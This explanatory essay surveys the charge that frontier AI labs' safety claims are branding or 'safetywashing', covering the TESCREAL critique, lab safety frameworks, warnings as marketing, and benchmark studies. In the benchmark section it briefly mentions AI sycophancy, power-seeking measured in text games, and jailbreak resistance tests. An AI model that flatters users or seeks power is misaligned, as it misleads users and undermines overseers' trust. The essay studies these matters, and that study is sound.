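# The view that AI labs' safety differences are branding, and the charge of "safetywashing"

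## Who holds the view and what it claims

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most observers describe their long-term aim as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system able to do most or all intellectual tasks. The term has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites a more commercial definition from OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI arrives once AI can create $100 billion in profits.

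Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and stay within the limits that its makers intend. Frontier labs present it as a central part of their safety work, though some emphasize it more than others. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has pitched itself as the more responsible and safety-minded company since its founders quit OpenAI.

A group of scholars doubts that the leading AI labs differ much on safety. They think the labs share one outlook, and that the labs' talk of safety mainly helps them sell products and gain power. Other researchers, who take severe AI risk seriously, argue that much of what the field reports as safety progress is ordinary capability progress under another name. The two criticisms sound alike, but they come from rival camps and support different conclusions.

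### Ethics and safety

AI ethics scholars study harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. AI safety researchers work mainly on severe risks from more advanced systems, including the loss of human control. The two camps mean different things by "alignment". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the safety camp as treating alignment as a problem of control, which involves specifying an objective and keeping the system to it. It describes the ethics camp as treating alignment as a problem of justice and asking whose interests the objective represents.

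Ethics scholars also argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms that people, often from marginalised groups, already suffer. The other side complains that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" give engineers little to implement.

The safety and ethics camps seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields.

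For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers on how far each engaged with the other camp. The model classified 95.4% of them as disengaged. Only 32 papers were written to discredit the other side, and this was more common among ethics papers than safety papers. The lack of direct debate in papers may be one reason why so much of the quarrel over the labs' motives reaches readers through books, podcasts and social media. Kasirzadeh, who also lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind, and Gyevnár warn against the caricatures that safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should dominate our moral priorities) and that ethics scholars simply deny what AI can do.

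### The critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, is one of four people whose names recur on the ethics side. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported, the company forced her out after a dispute over a paper she wrote with Emily Bender and others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" covered the risks of large language models. By the middle of that month, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

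Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, worked on Google's ethical AI team and is now DAIR's director of research. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, co-wrote with Gebru the paper that introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru trace the race to AGI to these ideologies.

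These four are close colleagues. Gebru has written with Bender and with Torres, Hanna works at Gebru's institute, and Gebru's praise appears on the jacket of Bender and Hanna's 2025 book. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers.

Gebru also has a technical reason for paying little attention to differences between labs. In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, she argued that one giant model for every purpose is "never going to be safe", because nobody has defined its task. Engineers can test a speech recogniser because it has a known kind of input and a known correct output, whereas a chatbot takes anything and may produce anything. Her example was Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, which doctors have used for patient notes. In one case it turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into a statement that he had a knife and had killed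 people. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, finds the same objection in Gebru's paper with Torres. If the objection is right, careful and careless labs are both building something that cannot be made safe, so their sincerity hardly matters. Evidence about branding would neither support nor refute this engineering claim.

### Boosters and doomers

*The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, is the fullest popular statement of the outlook. It opens with a meeting in late 2023, one of a series on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate. OpenAI's head of preparedness and a cofounder of Anthropic attended, along with academics, investors and civil-rights groups. Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities that AI would end in catastrophe or go well. The answers on doom ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

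Bender and Hanna think the question was a bad one. They write that the figures rest on fantasy, not data, and appeal partly because they let powerful people picture themselves as saviours. The same people, they argue, overlook harm that has already happened. The book's examples include two arrests by Detroit police after false facial-recognition matches. Police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in 2020, and in 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours when she was eight months pregnant.

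"Boosters", who expect AI to solve humanity's problems, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity, usually appear as opposites. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argued that both groups believe AI is a real and single thing, imminent and inevitable. She said they differ only on what it will do, and so "these are the same position with just a different twist at the end". On this view, warning that a product could kill everyone is a kind of hype, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Hanna added that the two groups move in the same circles, and that many people who work on alignment have jobs in the industry and do not oppose building AI.

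The argument explains well why a lab's warning should not automatically be credited as a confession against interest. It is weaker as a description of everyone who worries about catastrophe, because some of them want governments to halt the technology and so plainly do not think it inevitable. Fortune reported in September 2026, for example, that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Two firms may also share the belief that AI will be immensely powerful but act differently, with one testing its models for longer or refusing a contract that the other accepts.

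Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, and models have become far more capable since. That weakens the charge that talk of powerful AI is fantasy, but not the charge that companies profit from such talk.

### What they say about named labs

"The differences between the labs are branding" is a summary of this position, not a quotation from any of the four. Their statements about particular companies are more scattered.

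Gebru came closest to a direct comparison in a post of 20 March 2026. According to the paraphrase in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic vs OpenAI Ethics Playbook* (2026), she wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was presenting his company as the ethical alternative to OpenAI, much as OpenAI had presented itself against Google in 2015. The parallel has some force, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit with altruistic aims and later took a commercial form. But it concerns how the companies describe themselves and doesn't establish whether their practices differ. In the same month, after Sanders made a video about AI and privacy, Gebru wrote that "Bernie's job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic" and described a long-running "corporate psyop".

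Others group the labs without comparing them. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, names DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies racing to build AGI. Hanna, in the KQED interview, listed Anthropic as the most notable of OpenAI's "offshoots". Bender and Hanna devoted a live episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Anthropic Imagines a Very Special Boy* (2026), to the constitution Anthropic wrote to shape the character of its chatbot, Claude. In it, Bender described the company's staff as deep in their own "interactive fiction". Bender and Hanna treat the constitution as another example of a story the whole industry tells, though a supporter of Anthropic would cite it as a real difference between labs.

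Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She also said that, since its first safety policy, the company had focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on everyday harms such as chatbot errors.

### Three claims

The view is easier to test in parts, because the parts need different evidence and can fail separately.

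One claim is that the labs share an ideology. Gebru and Torres make this case in the TESCREAL paper, and Torres has restated it since. The claim is about history and belief, so the relevant evidence is what founders and staff have written, who funded them and where they disagree.

Another claim is that safety talk works as advertising. Bender and Hanna argue this in print, as does the AI Now Institute, which holds that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Bender repeated the point to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Showing that a warning is sincere doesn't refute this claim, since an honest warning can still attract investors. But the modest version of the claim is that warnings help sales, while the stronger version is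 that companies issue them for that reason.

The remaining claim is that much reported safety progress is really capability progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues made this claim in *Safetywashing* (2024) after finding that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models, largely track general ability. The claim is about measurement and doesn't depend on any view of anyone's beliefs or motives.

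The three claims, even if true, do not show that the labs' differences are only branding. For that, the labs would also have to behave much alike when safety means giving something up. Companies with a common ideology, a profitable reputation and poor benchmarks could still differ in what they refuse to release.

### "Safetywashing" and safety branding

The word "safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing", the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. By 2019, technology critics already had a related term, "ethics washing", for companies making a shallow show of ethical behaviour. Elettra Bietti used it in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020), written that year.

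Scholl (2022) popularized the term "safetywashing" among safety researchers with *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. The post's example was a start-up that trained models to operate other software and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". AI ethics circles may have used the word first. One commenter remembered hearing it there often in 2018, though Scholl had searched for it before posting and found little.

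Six months later, Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, applied the idea to companies that mislead people about how much they prioritize safety. A company might set up a safety team and publicize it to the press, but give it little power. It might also talk about "safety" when the work is really about making a model unbiased or inoffensive. A commenter objected that making a model unbiased is a way of making it safe, and that the term "safety-washing" could be used to attack anyone with a different approach. The worry was well founded. Vaintrob objects to companies passing off work on bias as safety, while Khlaaf faults Anthropic for attending to catastrophe at the expense of present harm. A lab could hardly satisfy both critics, so the accusation means little until the accuser says what counts as safety.

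Ren and colleagues gave the word a narrower meaning that avoids part of this problem. They use it for presenting a technique as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves the system's other properties, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The idea can be traced to the same forum thread, where the top comment under Scholl's post came from "Dan H", evidently Dan Hendrycks, who is listed last on the 2024 paper. He was promoting a questionnaire on which researchers who claimed to reduce existential risk would have to show that they were not merely advancing capabilities.

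Safety branding is the use of a reputation for safety to win customers, staff, investors or political influence. It differs from safetywashing, since a company can build such a brand on excellent safety work, and an academic with nothing to sell can safetywash by mistake.

The paper by Ren and colleagues lends less support to Gebru, Torres, Bender and Hanna than its title suggests. Nine of its twelve authors list as an affiliation the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the camp that the ethics scholars criticise. The AI Now Institute has mocked "Humanity's Last Exam", a test that the center created with the company Scale AI, as grandiosely named and narrow. Ren and colleagues also did not set out to compare labs. They assess benchmarks and propose better safety research as the remedy, though they criticise some labs in passing, for example Google DeepMind for reporting an unsuitable bias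 benchmark as a safety measure.

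## Evidence from what labs say: shared ideology and warnings of danger

Gebru and Torres's "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in First Monday in April 2024, makes the fullest case for a common outlook. Gebru had wanted to write about eugenics and its influence on the wish to build AGI. She and Torres said at a live event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the same people kept turning up in several movements, and that having to explain who belonged to which kept stalling the draft. They used the acronym to avoid this problem. Torres had been a longtermist for years, so part of the account comes from a former insider.

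### The argument of the TESCREAL paper

According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting on projects and on money passing between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Globaia describes the seven ideologies roughly as follows.

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves until they become "posthuman".
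- Extropianism: intelligence and lifespan can expand without limit, driven by technology and free markets.
- Singularitarianism: AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop and leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism: our descendants, some of them digital, should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: people can train themselves to reason better, and those who do should worry about AI.
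- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can.
- Longtermism: the far future may hold so many people (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate is 10⁵⁸) that it outweighs almost everything happening now.

Gebru and Torres put transhumanism at the root of the bundle. Julian Huxley, who named it in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The early eugenicists tried to change the population over generations by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics, which hopes to improve people within one generation through genetic engineering and similar technologies, and they treat the whole bundle as an example of it. They also see older eugenic attitudes in the bundle, such as a fixation on IQ. They argue that its followers promise paradise if AGI goes well, warn of extinction if it goes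 badly, and use both claims to justify building it themselves.

The paper then describes who funded the labs. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with early funding from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion when they started OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, later gave it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

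Globaia's list puts $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose executive director advises xAI. The safetywashing paper lists the same center as an affiliation for most of its authors. So we can't tell from such a tie whether someone will defend or attack the field's safety claims.

### From common origins to common practice

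The record of founders and funders is good evidence that the early labs came out of one circle, but much weaker evidence about how they behave now. By 2023 Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had reached a reported $10 billion, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and an investor that large has its own reasons to care what the company does. The same circle also funded people who want the labs' work stopped. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who thinks AGI will almost certainly kill everyone.

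Gebru and Torres grant that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the funding.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agrees that much of Silicon Valley argues from premises that outsiders rarely see, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. But people who share these premises can still hold opposing beliefs. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause on AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both assume liberal democracy and seem to agree on little else. An effective altruist may also worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

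Torres answers this by comparing effective altruists with "effective accelerationists", who want AI as fast as possible. In an article that Gebru's institute quotes, Torres finds the two groups' visions of the future "more or less identical". At the Truthdig event, Torres added that they differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody.

Torres is probably right about the hoped-for future, but the estimated chance of disaster matters a great deal to whether labs differ on safety. A company that puts it at 20 percent has more reason to test longer and release later than one that puts it near zero. Brennan also notes that Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky supports similar policies even though he wants a very different future from Torres, and Andreessen opposes those policies even though he wants a future similar to Yudkowsky's. A person's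 vision of the far future therefore seems to be a poor guide to what they would have a lab do next year.

The people building AGI don't agree on what it is, so it is also risky to treat them as a single target. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who popularised the term, described a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin it, required only a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a well-educated human. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Gebru and Torres use this disagreement as evidence that nobody can say what would count as a safe AGI, but it also counts against the idea that the builders share one aim.

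At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed people in the circle, who set up OpenAI to save humanity. Later, she said, some of OpenAI's staff found it insufficiently committed to effective altruism and left to found Anthropic. Gebru sees this as one group repeating itself. The same history can also be read as people with a common background disagreeing strongly enough to leave and compete.

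### Testing a system with no defined job

Gebru's engineering objection is that nobody can properly test a model with no defined task, and it doesn't depend on any of this history. She and Torres apply it to AGI in the paper's abstract. They add that testers of such a system can't tell users what not to use it for. They want researchers to build "well-scoped" systems instead, such as a tool that detects a crop disease or translates a particular language.

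The paper's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. The example supports the engineering argument but fits the historical one less well. Meta is not among the labs whose founders and funders the paper ties to the bundle, so a company evidently doesn't need those ties to build an unscoped system.

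Some of Gebru's opponents accept a version of the point. In the journal Science, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues urge governments to prepare for AI systems that cannot be safely tested. Yoshua Bengio is among the researchers Gebru accused at the Truthdig event of having become doomers. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the TESCREAL paper and calls on the field to choose a different goal.

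The argument is a convincing case against certifying a general model as safe for every use, but it doesn't show that testing such a model is useless. A tester can pick one dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and measure how far a model gets. Two general models may do very differently on that test, so one lab's product can be less dangerous than another's even if neither deserves to be called safe. A narrow job doesn't guarantee safety either. Whisper, the transcription model that turned a necklace into a knife, has a very clearly defined job, which made the error easier to recognise but didn't prevent it.

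### What the labs' frameworks count as a catastrophe

The labs' own safety frameworks are more direct evidence of a shared outlook. In these published documents, each company names the dangerous abilities it will watch for and the safeguards it will apply if they appear. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that the frameworks differ only in name and structure. They converge on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and loss of control over AI. Most set no threshold for discrimination, so a model could disadvantage Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice without triggering any safeguard.

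Silva and Oduro name two exceptions among the frameworks that the 2026 International AI Safety Report covers. The framework from the chip company NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. The framework from Cohere, a model developer, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as discriminatory outcomes.

This is better evidence than the founders' biographies, because the frameworks are recent and commit the companies to something. It supports Gebru and Torres on the important point that most labs define "safety" in nearly the same way and leave out much of what AI ethics scholars study. It does not show that the labs protect people equally well from the dangers they do include. Two companies can list the same three dangers but set very different thresholds and differ greatly in how carefully they keep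 to them. The companies may also handle discrimination under other policies.

Silva and Oduro took the survey of frameworks from others, but they did their own count of research papers, using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and in 2025 they overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

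That last result is partly due to the definitions, since Silva and Oduro told the models to classify most work on social bias as ethics. A more reliable figure is that only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race, whichever field they belonged to, described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Even papers that found that toxicity filters and similar safety measures harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem.

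Another of their results fits less well with the picture of a field preoccupied with catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Worry about catastrophe may ultimately motivate some of that work, but the published research seems much less focused on it than the frameworks are.

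### Warnings as advertising

The claim that warnings sell products became common in commentary in 2026. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a modest version of it, that a warning of extinction can also be a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) makes a stronger claim that is much harder to establish: when insiders speak of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment.

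Bender's comment to the BBC that spring was about the whole industry. In "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", she called the companies' alarms part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab reported. She traces the pattern to the start of the field. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she writes that John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label to tie together the diverse problems in a funding proposal, so "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use. If she is right, the charge applies to every company that uses the term, and it can't show that one lab exaggerates more or less than another.

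Gebru gave her own version in a November interview for Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She thinks the talk of danger carries a coded message that there will be utopia if the good people control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning more loudly because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She then said that the companies were using the same talk as an excuse not to go public. This makes her theory hard to test. If warnings are evidence of salesmanship both before a share sale and when a sale is postponed, it is difficult to see what a company could do that would count against the charge.

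Gebru's best example is Musk, who signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on large AI experiments and then launched xAI. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said he launched it one day after signing, while Globaia says it was three months. But Gebru also recalled asking him in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human being and AI could. He may well have believed that and still wanted to be the one in charge of developing AI.

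Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) provides more concrete evidence of exaggeration. It discusses a frightening anecdote about OpenAI's GPT-4 that public speakers have often repeated. OpenAI told the story in the model's system card, a document that companies publish voluntarily to describe a model's training and failures, but left out the prompts and interventions that humans had used to help the model. The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was and, whether or not OpenAI intended that, gave the company free publicity.

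A warning can be both true and good for sales, because the ability that makes a product dangerous is often the one customers want. A model that can turn a software flaw into a working attack is useful to criminals, and also to a bank that wants to test its defences. But the profit motive does make the warning less informative. Suppose a company would issue a warning nine times in ten if its product were dangerous, and six times in ten if it were not, because warnings attract attention. Someone who thought the product was 50 percent likely to be dangerous should raise that only to 60 percent after hearing the warning. To become much more confident, they would need evidence from people who gain nothing from the answer.

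### Three tests of the advertising claim

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it held back general release and launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cybersecurity benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

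That June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a large and real jump in writing exploits, meaning working attacks on known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding new flaws, because spending on the search had surged along with the number of flaws reported.

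The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also judged the model a step up from its predecessors, with significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, had made an alarming video about the model. After being accused of exaggerating, he said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether the model's abilities had been overstated. On this evidence, Bender's word "unsubstantiated" is wrong for the claims about exploits but may be fair for the claims about finding flaws.

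The second test came on 28 July, when Anthropic reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. The model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) is promotional, but it says that neither result affects any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on an outside cryptography blog, warned that the two results differed greatly in quality.

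People with no interest in flattering Anthropic took the HAWK result seriously. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, reported the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). So the claim that the AI was powerful was true in this case. But breaking a signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed gives almost no support to warnings of extinction.

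Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic bears on motive. Coxon, a researcher, quit in 2026 out of fear that AI would wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within about ten years. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, and complains that Coxon offered little detail and no evidence. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

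Jones is right that a resignation is not evidence that anyone will die, but it is some evidence of sincerity, because someone who only wanted to help sell Anthropic's models had no reason to quit. The news could still have made those models sound powerful, whatever Coxon intended.

Sincerity is also a problem for the critics. If people at the labs believe in a coming apocalypse, as Gebru and Torres argue, they don't need a commercial motive to warn of one. Duran came close to this point in the November interview when he said that these people already think in apocalyptic terms and like to see themselves as heroes, which complicates the self-serving story. Gebru agreed that they want to save the world. A warning can be both sincere and self-interested, but critics who accept this can no longer claim that companies issue warnings only to sell their products.

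Warnings can also hurt the industry, since frightened voters may demand regulation. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, David Futrelle (2026) argued for fearing AI and regulating it aggressively. Gebru's sharpest evidence against OpenAI, which she recalled at the Truthdig event, is that the company told the US Congress that AI needed regulation but talked of pulling out of the European Union when the EU moved to regulate it.

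## Evidence from benchmarks: capability gains counted as safety gains

Labs also back their safety claims with benchmark scores, but a model can do better on a safety test because it has become better at tests in general. Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens. They want safety research to produce differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what a more capable model would bring anyway. If a company trains a bigger model in the usual way and its truthfulness score goes up, the model may really be more truthful, but the company has made no differential progress.

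### How the method works

Ren and colleagues first scored 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Because the benchmarks use different scales, the researchers standardised each score by converting it to the number of standard deviations above or below the models' average on that benchmark.

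They then reduced each model's twelve scores to one with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

Capabilities score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's standardised score on the first benchmark, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, and within that limit the method uses the weights that spread the models' combined scores as widely as possible. This single score captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

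The last step was to compare the capabilities score with each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. This statistic ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which they rank the models. If there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9.

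Ren and colleagues write this as 90%. They also oriented every safety scale so that a higher score meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means safety gets worse as capability grows.

For comparison, they note that maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treat a correlation below 40% as low.

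### What tracked capability

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
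| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy on MMLU) |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

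About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. The ethics results suggest that this may be because some benchmarks test knowledge, while others test how a model tends to behave. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration. Sycophancy benchmarks measure behaviour, as does MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records power-seeking and harm. MACHIAVELLI's correlation with general capability was −49.9%. Ren and colleagues offer the distinction between knowledge and behaviour only tentatively, because they think intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks will track capability.

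WMDP scores tend to fall as models become more capable, and this correlation is about as strong as QuALITY's positive one. A company can't improve its WMDP score by training a bigger model, so Ren and colleagues consider the test hard to misuse for safetywashing. The result also means that a more capable model isn't safer overall just because it is more truthful, since it will usually know more about weapons too.

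Bias, a central concern of AI ethics scholars, did fairly well. The worst results were in areas that AI safety researchers favour, including alignment, as measured by MT-Bench, and scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. According to Ren and colleagues, scalable oversight has caught on among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not much elsewhere. This criticism is similar to that of Gebru and Torres, who also think one social circle has too much influence over what counts as safety.

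The high correlations for alignment and scalable oversight, however, show that these benchmarks are poor measures of safety, not that alignment or oversight is the same thing as capability. A high score on QuALITY, which researchers use as a source of hard questions for experiments on supervision, shows that a model reads well, but it needn't show that people can supervise the model. Someone who fears losing control of AI would be unlikely to accept MT-Bench, which grades 80 conversations, as a test of that danger. Ren and colleagues concede that current benchmarks may miss the failures that matter most.

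### How a worse-calibrated model can get a better score

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two terms:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

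Here c is the model's confidence and a is how often it is right when it has that confidence. The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, whether or not its confidence is reliable.

Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration term is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a total of 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence. Its calibration term is 0.10² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, for a total of 0.0575. Lower scores are better, so model B scores much better even though it is worse calibrated.

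RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term alone. It ranks the two models correctly, with 0 for A and 0.10 for B. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error. A company that reported Brier scores could therefore claim better calibration almost every time it released a more accurate model. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy may barely change.

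### From a poor benchmark to safetywashing

Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which capability work gets counted as safety work. The first is association: people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety. The second is public relations, where a company tries to look responsible by reporting safety scores that track capability, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. The third is funding, since researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

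Only the public relations route resembles the charge that Bender and Hanna make. Ren and colleagues don't measure how common any of the three routes is. Their one example involving a named lab is Google DeepMind's use of BBQ Disambiguated as a safety metric for its Gemma models. BBQ is a bias test, but the passages in its disambiguated questions supply the answers, so these questions mainly test reading. The test's designers included them as a contrast to the ambiguous questions, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues call Google DeepMind's choice a mistake, which is a milder charge than deception.

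Ren and colleagues want the designers of every new safety benchmark to publish its capabilities correlation and to look for safety properties that don't improve with capability alone. They also want companies to stop claiming safety improvements unless safety has improved by more than capability gains would explain. They think the simpler norm of comparing safety methods only on the same underlying model is too weak, because researchers in earlier work on image recognition had measures that controlled for capability and drifted away from them.

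### Limits of the 2024 results

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. Truthfulness, for example, is worth having even if it improves simply because models get bigger. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should focus their effort on problems that ordinary progress won't fix. A benchmark can also have a low correlation and still be bad, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

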